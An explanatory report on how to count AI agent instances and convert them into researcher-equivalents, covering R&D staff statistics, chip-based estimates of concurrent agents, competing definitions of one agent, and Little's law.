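# Counting AI agent instances and researcher-equivalents as a measure of the automated AI research workforce

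## What are agent instances and researcher-equivalents, and why count them?

An agent instance is one running copy of an AI model that uses software tools to work through a multi-step task. Researcher-equivalents express the work of these copies as the number of human researchers needed to do it in the same time. AI companies now run large numbers of instances on their own research, and these two units are a common way to describe them as a workforce.

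Companies can easily publish a count of agent instances, but governments want the number of researcher-equivalents. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, has a fictional company running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer. An official cannot work out from either figure whether the company has gained the labour of a few hundred extra researchers or a hundred thousand. Anthropic has also described the prospect without counting agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported its scenario in which companies of 100 people could do the work of organisations of 100,000. Converting between the two kinds of figure requires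 a series of assumptions.

### One research task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that repeated documents in the training data make a small language model worse at answering questions. She wants to train the model twice, once with the repeats and once without, and compare the results. At nine in the morning she asks an agent to run the experiment. The times and rates in this example are invented.

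The model behind the agent handles text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce output, and every step the agent takes is inference. On its own, a model only turns one stretch of text into another. It becomes an *agent* when a program runs it in a loop, executing each command the model writes and returning the result as new text so the model can write the next command. Researchers have not agreed on exactly what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of such systems, does not choose among the existing definitions and instead combines elements that bear on a system's economic and scientific impact.

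The process that starts at nine is one *instance*, or copy, of the agent. It can start other instances, called *subagents*, and give them parts of the job.

| Time | What happens | Instances open | Instances working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | The first instance reads the existing code and plans the test | 1 | 1 |
| 9:30–10:00 | One subagent writes the filter for repeats, another prepares the test questions, and the first instance waits | 3 | 2 |
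| 10:00–10:10 | The first instance joins the pieces and starts both training runs | 1 | 1 |
| 10:10–12:40 | The small models train, and the first instance waits | 1 | 0 |
| 12:40–13:00 | The first instance compares the results and writes a one-page summary | 1 | 1 |

*Concurrency* is the number of instances open or running at the same moment. Here, at most three instances were open at once, and at most two were producing output. An average of 1.25 were open over the morning. An *agent-hour* is one instance running for one hour. The three instances were open for a total of five agent-hours and worked for two of them.

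*Serial speed* is how fast a single instance works. Engineers measure it in tokens per second or as a multiple of human speed. At 40 tokens per second, an instance would write about 30 words every second, but much of that text is planning and dead ends, so the multiple of human speed on a finished task is more useful for comparing workforces. If instances finish in two agent-hours what would take a skilled engineer eight hours of hands-on work, they work at four times human speed. *Task quality* is how often and how well the work meets the standard of a skilled human. If a researcher checks ten summaries written by instances and eight hold up, task quality is roughly 0.8.

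*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and assembling the data), running them, and analysing the results. In the example, the researcher supplied the idea and the agent did most of the rest. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the work of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting unexpected results, from that of research engineers, such as writing code and monitoring runs. It found that AI systems currently appear to be most valuable for engineering.

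### From instances to researcher-equivalents

The quantities from that morning combine into a simple identity:

researcher-equivalents = instances × share of time working × speed relative to a human × task quality × (1 − parallelisation penalty)

The first two terms together give the average number of instances working at once. The speed term converts machine hours into human hours, and the quality term discounts work that fails. The parallelisation penalty is the loss when adding workers to a problem does not speed it up in proportion, for example because they repeat one another's work or wait for the same result.

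A company might have 1,000 instances open at any moment, all doing work like the example. If the share of time working is 0.4 (two hours in five), the speed is 4 and the quality is 0.8, the total is 1,000 × 0.4 × 4 × 0.8 = 1,280. A penalty of one half reduces this to 640 researcher-equivalents. For the same company, a more sceptical analyst might put the share at 0.2, the speed at 2 and the quality at 0.5, which gives 100 after the same penalty.

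Each term is disputed. The number of instances depends on whether the morning's work counts as one agent's or three agents'. The share of time working depends on whether waiting for a training run counts as work, as it usually does for a salaried human. Speed depends on which human is the baseline, since a company's best engineer may be several times faster than its median one. Quality is hard to reduce to a fraction because failures have such different consequences. A script that crashes takes one more attempt, a wrong result that nobody catches may set a team back a month, and on a task beyond the model's ability a thousand copies may get no further than one. The penalty is probably the hardest to observe, because an analyst would have to know how fast the same research would have gone with fewer agents.

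If an analyst sets the penalty to whatever makes the two sides agree, the formula holds for any company and carries no information. It is useful only when someone measures each term separately and explains how.

### How statisticians count human researchers

Government statisticians faced a similar problem in counting research staff. In June 1963 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) met national experts in Frascati, Italy, and the resulting manual is now the worldwide standard for statistics on research and development (R&D). The seventh edition, *Frascati Manual 2015*, defines two measures of research staff. Headcount is the total number of individuals who contribute to a unit's own R&D during a period, usually a calendar year. Full-time equivalent (FTE) is the hours actually spent on R&D in a period divided by the hours conventionally worked in that period.

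A small laboratory shows how the two come apart. It has four people, each of whom matches one of the manual's own examples:

- a full-time employee who does nothing but research all year (1 FTE)
- a full-time employee who gives 30% of the year to research (0.3 FTE)
- a full-time researcher who is there for only six months (0.5 FTE)
- a part-time employee on a 40% contract who spends 60% of that time on research and stays for half the year (0.12 FTE).

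The laboratory has 1.92 FTEs. Its headcount depends on the counting method. If both half-year people leave at the end of June, the headcount is two on 31 December, three on average over the year and four in total for the year. The manual allows all three methods, recommends counting on a fixed date, and warns that the total for the year is prone to double counting.

The OECD asks for both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTEs) because research is the main job of some people and a sideline for others. Counting only the first group would understate the research effort, and counting everyone who does any research would overstate it. FTE is the main statistic for international comparisons.

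A company's statement that it runs a certain number of agents at any one time is close to a headcount on a fixed date. The total number of instances it started in a month would probably be much larger, and a subagent that lasted half an hour would count as much as an instance that ran for a week. Agent counts have no threshold comparable to the one the manual uses for people. It recommends checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, made a significant contribution, and it excludes from the headcount anyone who is not in the FTE total.

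The manual's other safeguard does not work for machines. By convention no person can account for more than one FTE in a year, so a country's FTE total can never exceed its headcount. But an AI instance has no working day. If 20 days are a tenth of a working year, a full-time employee works about 200 days a year, or 1,600 hours at eight hours a day, while a calendar year has 8,760 hours. An instance that ran without a break at human speed and quality would therefore work as many hours as about 5.5 full-time employees. This matters for the identity above, which compares an hour of machine work with an hour of human work. Its 640 researcher-equivalents are 640 people working at any moment, day and night, and a company would need about 3,500 full-time employees to keep that many working all year. Either figure is defensible, but a published figure should come with its convention about hours.

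The manual classifies staff by the tasks they perform and warns against relying on job title, degree or seniority. It defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". Technicians apply concepts and methods, normally under a researcher's supervision, and their typical tasks include preparing computer programs and carrying out experiments. By these definitions, the agent in the example did mostly a technician's work. Mint reported that Anthropic's assessment of its own research in August 2026 found no measured area in which Claude operated fully autonomously. A count of "researcher-equivalents" may therefore consist largely of technicians' work, which is valuable but does not necessarily advance a field as fast as the same amount of researchers' work would.

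### Why governments want the number

In most industries, the size of the research staff is mainly of interest for economic statistics. AI research differs because AI systems can do some of the research. If they help build better AI systems, which then do more of the work, progress may speed up with little change in the number of people employed.

Toner and colleagues, reporting on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe two ways this could raise the risks of AI. Humans would oversee less of the research process, and they would have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. Participants disagreed widely about how likely an extreme acceleration is, but they broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now. Toner and colleagues describe the danger as "major strategic surprise" because the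 acceleration could happen in secret inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside.

If AI research doubles its pace, a government that takes a year to write a rule will finish it facing the systems it would otherwise have expected after two years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. Its central estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Chan and colleagues add that institutions may not speed up along with the technology, and that faster automated researchers also produce more experiments, code and decisions for humans to review.

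How much extra labour is needed to speed up progress is a separate question, and estimates differ widely. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through its staff's productivity would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about one of Anthropic's models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that the same doubling would take a labour speed-up of about five times. Even with a perfect count of researcher-equivalents, a government would have to choose between these views before it could say how much time it had.

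At present it does not have the count either. Toner and colleagues write that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases, and that early transparency laws do not focus on it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. Even invited outsiders face limits on what they can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show other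 developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Companies have begun to set their own warning thresholds, and the best known concerns the pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions for crossing Anthropic's threshold: the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic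 risks from them were low.

A change in the pace of research becomes visible only after months of results, which uses up some of the time a warning should provide. The size of the workforce is an input to research, so in principle it could change before the pace does. It could also change very quickly. A company that wants a thousand more human researchers has to find, hire and train them, but Chan and colleagues point out that copies of an automated researcher could multiply for as long as there is computing power to run them.

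## How many agents can a given stock of chips run at once?

Outsiders can seldom count a company's agents, but they can estimate its chips from sales data and financial reports. Forecasts of AI workforces therefore often start from hardware and divide the computing available by the computing that one agent needs:

agents = chips × share of chips running agents × agents per chip

The company decides what share of its chips run agents, since it also needs chips for training, experiments and customers. The number of agents per chip depends on the model, how much text each agent is working with and how fast it has to work. On identical hardware, this number can vary by a factor of several hundred.

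### What one agent needs from a chip

An AI chip has processors, which do arithmetic, and fast memory beside them. People usually quote the arithmetic speed, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Memory capacity (how much data the memory holds) and memory bandwidth (how much data can move between memory and processors each second) also limit the chip.

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires a full pass through the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. The chips also store a record of the text so far, called the *KV cache* after the "keys" and "values" computed for each earlier token. Without it, they would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token, but the cache takes up memory, and the chips must read it again each time.

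In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of fast memory and can move 576 TB a second. The weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB), and a request with 8,000 tokens of text adds a cache of only about 0.28 GB.

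The rack handles a request in two stages. The first, *prefill*, processes all the input text in parallel and fills the cache, at a rate limited by arithmetic speed. The second, *decoding*, generates the answer token by token and is limited by memory bandwidth. To generate one token for a single request, the rack must read all 500 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds and leaves the processors mostly idle.

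Operators avoid this waste by *batching*, or serving many requests together. With 100 requests in a batch, the rack reads the weights once and each request's cache separately. Each step then moves about 528 GB instead of 500 GB but produces 100 tokens instead of one.

Batching more requests together stops raising a rack's total throughput once the arithmetic for all the requests takes as long as the memory traffic. Epoch AI estimates that this happens at about 870 simultaneous requests per rack, for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Adding requests beyond that point only slows each one down.

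Real racks are slower than this theory predicts. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of a closely related Kimi model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised bandwidth. Correcting for this lowered the estimate for one rack from about 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

### Why longer texts mean fewer agents

An agent's *context*, the text that the model takes into account at each step, grows as the agent works because it keeps every file the agent opens and every command result. Epoch AI applied its corrected model to all the GB200 chips and their successors, the GB300s, that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, and required a speed of at least 35 tokens a second for each user. Dividing the chips' total output by that minimum gives the largest number of requests they could serve at once.

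| Input per request | Total output, tokens a second | Most requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | about 14 million |

Making the input 16 times longer cuts the number of requests by a factor of 40. An estimate of the number of agents that ignores context length could therefore be more than ten times too high or too low.

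These figures assume that the chips process each request's input from scratch, but agents mostly reread text that the chips have already processed. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of the tokens agents used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, came from stored prompts. If the operator keeps the processed text cached between steps, the chips skip most of the prefill but need memory to hold the cache.

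Memory capacity is a separate limit. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that a system running agents can run out of memory while it still has spare arithmetic speed and bandwidth. Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token, so a long session of 262,000 tokens needs roughly 9 GB. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20.7 TB of memory, which leaves room for about 2,200 such sessions after the weights are loaded, or 31 per chip.

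If all those sessions generate text at once, the rack has to read its entire memory for every step. At 576 TB a second it can do so about 28 times a second, so each session gets at most about 28 tokens a second. For any chip with full memory, bandwidth divided by capacity gives the top speed of each copy, unless the model can skip part of its cache.

An agent needs much less from the chips while it is waiting. The agent in the first section's example needed no arithmetic or bandwidth during the two and a half hours it waited for a training run. An operator can move such an agent's cache to slower memory or to disk and bring it back later, which SemiAnalysis, a chip industry analysis firm, describes as necessary for long conversations. The same chips can therefore support many more open agents than working ones.

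### AI 2027's calculation for 1,000 chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, sets out the hardware behind that scenario's workforce. It calculates how many copies of a model with 10 trillion weights could run on 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, of a specialised kind that a leading AI company might design for itself by 2027. Each chip would have 17.8 TB of fast memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB a second. That bandwidth is 200 times that of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, but the chip's arithmetic speed is only 100 times the H100's.

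One way to use the chips is to fit in as many copies as possible:

1. Each weight takes half a byte, so the model fills 5 TB of a chip's memory and leaves 12.8 TB.
2. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for caches.
3. With an average context of 20,000 tokens, Dean fits 440 copies on a chip. That allows 25 GB for each cache.
4. On 1,000 chips this makes 440,000 copies.
5. Each step reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB in total. At 720 TB a second, every copy writes 45 tokens a second.

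The other way is to make each copy as fast as possible:

1. Dean spreads the model over ten chips, which together move 7,200 TB a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 such groups.
2. Each group serves only ten copies, which makes 1,000 copies in total.
3. Each step reads 5 TB of weights and 0.25 TB of caches, or about 5.3 TB. Every copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second.

Dean expects a company to choose something in between. The forecast for early 2027 is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips, or 75,000 copies per 1,000 chips. The same arithmetic gives this speed if each loaded model spans four chips and serves 300 copies. The table also includes total output, which Dean does not give.

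| | Most copies | In between | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per loaded model | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Copies per loaded model | 440 | 300 | 10 |
| Data read per step | 16 TB | 12.5 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens a second, each copy | 45 | 230 | 1,350 |
| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 75,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens a second, all copies | 19.8 million | 17.3 million | 1.35 million |

The same 1,000 chips can thus run 440,000 agents or 1,000, but total output differs only by a factor of about 15. The middle column is perhaps the most useful, because a company that moved from the first arrangement to the second would lose five-sixths of its copies, but each remaining copy would work five times faster, so output would fall by only 13%. Someone who saw only the number of copies might wrongly conclude that the workforce had collapsed.

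These figures assume that the chips in a group exchange data fast enough not to delay one another. Dean states this assumption for the ten-chip case and adds that the forecast does not fully account for communication between chips. Dean is fairly confident that accounting for it would not change the results much.

The weakest step is the 440 copies per chip. Dean describes a cache of 20,000 tokens, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer, which multiply to 250 billion numbers for each copy. At one byte per number, each cache would be 250 GB and a chip would have room for 44 copies. Fitting 440 therefore requires compressing the cache tenfold, which the forecast does not mention.

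Compression on this scale is plausible. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache and would need only about 0.7 GB for 20,000 tokens, although it has a tenth as many weights as Dean's model. Without any compression, the 1,000 chips would run 44,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, for a total of 2 million tokens a second. The fast arrangement would slow to about 960 tokens a second per copy, for a total of 1 million, so nearly all the difference in output would disappear.

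The number of agents also depends on the share of chips used to run them. Dean assigns 6% of the company's computing to running AI researchers throughout 2027, and 35% to their experiments by the end of that year. The share for running researchers stays low because more researchers would have too little computing for their experiments. In the forecast, the number of copies doubles from 300,000 to 600,000 between the first and last quarters of 2027, while their combined output grows 3.7-fold, from 69 million to 258 million tokens a second. More copies and faster copies contribute about equally to this growth, part of which comes from using smaller models that Dean expects to be at least as capable.

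### What speed costs

Because the 1,000 chips cost the same however the company uses them, a token from one of the fastest copies in Dean's example costs about 15 times as much as a token from one of the slowest.

Companies that sell access to models face the same choice. The Tom's Hardware article *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes a SemiAnalysis test that measures both a chip's total output and the speed each user gets. A chip produces the most when it serves many users at once, but each user then waits longer for every word. Faster service costs more per token because the operator has to run smaller batches.

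Some hardware is suited only to running agents at high speed. Cerebras, a US chip company, builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer. By Dean's figures, its WSE-3 has a bandwidth of 21,000 TB a second, about 5,800 times the H100's, but a capacity of only 44 GB, about half the H100's. The 10-trillion-weight model would fill 114 of these chips before any agent started work. At Dean's price of $2 million to $3 million per chip, one loaded model would cost $230 million to $340 million. Such chips can run very fast copies, but running many copies with long contexts on them is expensive.

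A count of agents per chip therefore needs a stated speed. The AA-AgentPerf benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can support while meeting set speed targets. According to NVIDIA, whose chips are among those tested, the benchmark replays recorded coding sessions with 5,000 to 131,000 tokens per request, averaging about 27,000. It also simulates the pauses while an agent waits for a tool, with a median of one second.

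Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results of 57.5 concurrent agents per GB300 chip and 1.4 per older H200. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and they apply to agents with short pauses and moderate contexts. Sessions that wait hours for an experiment or contain ten times as much text would give a different count.

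The unit also varies between tests. According to *About InferenceX*, SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark, AgentX, measures load in whole "session trees", each consisting of a main conversation and any subagents it starts. A system that supports 100 session trees may be running several hundred agents if each subagent is counted separately.

### Epoch AI's count for chips made through 2027

The largest published estimate of this kind covers the whole world. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises the report that Li wrote for Epoch AI. The method has the same form as Dean's, but it starts from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, which is a bottleneck in chip production. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory, by value, in 2025.

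Li estimated how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make with the projected shipments of this memory from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents one such chip can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a leading model, such as those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a list of its research on the subject, reports a result of 33 million to 171 million concurrent agents.

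The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open model. That is 11 times the upper figure for leading models and 58 times the lower one. The difference comes entirely from the number of agents per chip, which is also the hardest input to check for the leading models. Outsiders can test an open model on their own hardware, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not disclose the size of their models. Li's estimate draws on memory supply, serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. The cost figure probably has to substitute for tests that only the companies can run.

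At the 57.5 agents per chip in Nvidia's benchmark results, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. If Li's hardware total is close to that, the range for leading models works out to one to five agents per chip.

The price of an agent-hour is similarly uncertain. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of the agents, working all year, would supply about 58 billion to 300 billion agent-hours. The implied price could therefore be between about $9 and $92 an agent-hour, depending on which revenue figure goes with which number of hours.

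Li and Bye's agent count is a theoretical maximum, even before they convert it into the working hours of full-time employees. They assume that every chip runs agents around the clock and that none trains a model or runs an experiment. They also warn that delays in building data centres could postpone the date when the hardware comes into use.

Dean expects the leading company to use 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing by the end of 2027, with 6% of that running AI researchers. Applying these shares to Epoch AI's range for the world's agents gives between about 300,000 and 2 million research agents at that company. Dean's own forecast for that date, 600,000 copies, falls within this range, although the two calculations use different chips and models. The agreement gives the forecast some support, but less than an independent estimate would, because both calculations use Dean's shares.

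Any such count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. To the extent that this reflects less computing per task, the same chips could run many more agents of today's ability a year from now. But companies may use the savings to run more capable models instead, in which case the number of agents might hardly change.

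### A measure of chips for running agents

Estimates over time usually need a common unit for different chips. Arithmetic speed (FLOP/s) is a poor choice for counting agents because inference performance can improve much more than raw arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

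The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once under a fixed reference workload. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The estimate depends on the chip's computing speed, memory capacity, bandwidth, links to other chips and support for lower-precision arithmetic.

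By this measure one GB300 does the work of eight H200s. It has only about 1.7 times the bandwidth and about twice the memory of an H200, so much of the gain must come from the other factors. Nvidia attributes its own benchmark results partly to the fast links that join 72 chips into one system.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to chip sales data. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew by a factor of 4.6 for agent workloads (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of only 2.6. Assuming that the number of possible agents grew in line with arithmetic speed would therefore miss more than half of the increase.

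The index estimates the hardware's theoretical performance and ignores differences in software and model efficiency. When Epoch AI tested it against Kimi K3, a newer open model, the real output of a GB300 was about half the modelled figure. An error of that size would halve a count of agents, but it matters less for growth rates if it stays similar from one chip to the next.

The reference workload affects the count even more. Its context is 262,000 tokens per copy, about 13 times the 20,000 in Dean's forecast and nearly ten times the average in AA-AgentPerf. With that much context, Dean's 1,000 chips would have room for only about 34,000 copies instead of 440,000, at the same 45 tokens a second.

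Growth in agent capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The step from the H200 to the GB300 was also unusually large, and Epoch AI expects the next one, to Nvidia's VR200, to raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold. Extending the 4.6-fold rate through 2027 would therefore probably overstate the number of agents the world's chips could run.

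## Why does the count depend on what is called one agent?

A figure for agents per chip is useful only if people agree on what counts as one agent, and they do not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This definition separates agents from chatbots, but it does not settle whether an agent and the two helpers it started count as one agent or three.

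### Six possible units

Someone counting agents could choose any of at least six units:

- A *model server* is a group of chips with one copy of the model loaded. The operator of the data centre would count these, from the records of the software that assigns chips to jobs.
- A *slot in a batch* is one place among the requests that a server handles together. The engineers who run the serving software would count slots, from its log of requests in progress.
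- A *context window* is one continuous stretch of text that the model works from. The developers of the agent program would count these, from the transcripts it saves.
- A *session* is one run of the agent program, with everything it has read and done so far. The company's software administrators would count sessions, from usage logs.
- A *top-level task* is one assignment from a person, including the work of every subagent it leads to. A research manager would count these, from a trace that links each request to everything that followed from it.
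- A *persistent named worker* is an agent with a lasting name and role, to which people send work over days or weeks. Its human colleagues would count these, from a team roster.

Suppose someone applies all six to the researcher's experiment on repeated documents at two different times. At 9:45, two subagents are working and the first instance is waiting for them. At 11:00, the small models are training.

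| Unit | Count at 9:45 | Count at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Model server | 1, shared with other users | 1, shared with other users |
| Slot in a batch | up to 2 | 0 |
| Context window | 3 | 1 |
| Session | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Top-level task | 1 | 1 |
| Persistent named worker | 0, unless the agent has a lasting name | 0, unless the agent has a lasting name |

The session count at 9:45 depends on a software setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, subagents in Claude Code work inside the session that started them, so the whole experiment is one session. An experimental feature called *agent teams*, off by default, adds *teammates*, each of which is a full, separate session. While the feature is on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate, even if the user never asked for a team, so the same experiment can take up three sessions. If the researcher launches the experiment from a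 script instead of an interactive session, Claude Code starts ordinary subagents and the count goes back to one.

The count from the usage log changes in the opposite direction. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, log entries from a subagent include its identifier, but entries from teammates that share the main window, which is the default, do not. Counting these identifiers would therefore give two helpers with the feature off and none with it on.

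Named workers are also hard to count. Staff can call on Claude from a Slack channel, where it works under a single identity shared by the whole organisation, so a roster would list one worker however many sessions were open under that name.

### What the logs record

Even with an agreed unit, the count depends on how each log records it. Claude Code's session counter rises whenever someone starts or resumes a session. It also rises when someone opens the dashboard for managing agents, so Anthropic suggests filtering out those entries. A resumed session normally keeps its session identifier, but clearing the conversation creates a new one. A researcher who opens a session on Monday and resumes it on Tuesday and Wednesday adds three to the counter but uses one identifier. If she clears the conversation twice in one sitting, she uses three identifiers.

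A separate counter measures active time, which excludes idle time but includes the time tools take to run. A session that runs a training script itself therefore counts as active until the script finishes, while a session that submits the same script to a computing cluster and stops counts as idle, although the agent has done the same work.

Companies that sell access to a model see much less of their customers' agents. Anthropic cannot reliably group the requests that arrive through its API, the interface for customers' software, into sessions. For API customers, it therefore analysed nearly a million individual tool calls and did not count agents. This limit matters less for a company's own research, because the company controls the agent program and can trace a task from start to finish. Anthropic's documentation describes such traces for Claude, in which each subagent's work appears under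 its parent's.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenRouter classifies each *API key*, the credential a customer's software uses to identify itself, as agentic, mixed or human. The category depends on a weighted score of seven signals, including how often the software calls tools, how many turns a conversation has and how long the gaps are. Under this classification, the seven-day average of token use was 7.3 trillion for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans as of August 2026. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* traces the figures to a newsletter from a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

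The rule measures how much traffic comes from agents, not how many agents there are, because one key may serve a hobbyist's single agent or a company's ten thousand. The line between agent and human use is also unclear. Mixed traffic grew 4.7-fold between February and August, and the agents' lead could be larger or smaller depending on how much of that traffic is theirs.

### Little's law

A result from queueing theory shows how each choice affects the count:

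average number open = number started per hour × hours each stays open

This is *Little's law*, which John Little proved in 1961. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short version of the proof. The total hours that agents were open during a period, divided by the length of the period, gives the average number open. The same total divided by the number of agents gives the average time each was open. Multiplying that average time by the number of agents started per hour cancels the number of agents and leaves the average number open.

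During the researcher's morning, three instances started in four hours, or 0.75 an hour. They were open for a total of five agent-hours, or about 1.67 hours each. Multiplying the starting rate by the average time open gives 1.25, the average number of instances open that morning.

Little shows that the law is exact for any finite period, even if arrivals come in bursts. If some agents were already running when the period began, the counter has to treat them as starts and include only the hours that fall within the period. The law also holds for each class of agent, so an analyst can apply it separately to subagents and their parents and add the results. It describes what has happened and cannot forecast by itself. It also gives averages, so the peak may be much higher.

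Anyone who uses Little's law has to decide what to count. Little's example is a supermarket that puts radio tags on its shopping carts to learn how long customers stay. He notes that the tags track carts, which several people may share, but he calls the unit a "customer" because nobody is likely to misunderstand. That choice is harmless for a supermarket, but the equivalent choice for AI agents can change the count severalfold.

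The law also implies that the same count at one moment can result from very different numbers of sessions started per hour. Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents at any one time would fit either 30,000 one-hour sessions or 1,250 day-long sessions starting every hour.

### One laboratory, counted several ways

Suppose a laboratory's agents finish 6,000 tasks a day, and each task takes one agent four hours. The laboratory starts 250 tasks an hour, so on average 250 × 4 = 1,000 agents are open at once. In each row of the table, the laboratory runs its agents differently but still finishes 6,000 tasks a day.

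| Arrangement | Started per day | Hours open | Average open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per task | 6,000 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Agents work twice as fast | 6,000 | 2 | 500 |
| Five subagents per task, counting every session | 36,000 | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| Five subagents per task, counting only parents | 6,000 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Three attempts per task, keeping one | 18,000 | 4 | 3,000 |
| A fresh context window every hour | 24,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
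| Session stays open through a 12-hour experiment | 6,000 | 16 | 4,000 |

Doubling the speed halves the count, because each agent is open for half as long. If the laboratory uses the spare capacity to take on 12,000 tasks a day, the count returns to 1,000. An outside observer would then see the same number of agents, although the laboratory's output had doubled. This assumes that everything an agent does becomes faster. If an agent spends two of its four hours running tools and only the model speeds up, a task takes three hours and the average count is 750 at the original number of tasks a day.

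With subagents, a parent divides each task into five parts and waits while five subagents work on them in parallel for 0.8 hours each. Together, the subagents still put in four agent-hours per task. On average, 250 × 0.8 = 200 parents and 1,250 × 0.8 = 1,000 subagents are open. The total rises to 1,200, but the number of working agents is still 1,000, and the other 200 are waiting parents. Counting only parents would show the workforce falling by 80%, and counting launches would show it growing sixfold.

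The one real effect of this reorganisation is that each result arrives after 48 minutes instead of four hours. This can speed up research where each experiment depends on the last. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, treats agent teams as a "parallelization technology" that lets one project use more computing at once. But neither 1,200 nor 200 measures the size of this speedup.

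Making three attempts at each task instead of one triples both the number of agents and the computing used. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if the best of three results is better than a single one, but the laboratory does not produce three times as much research.

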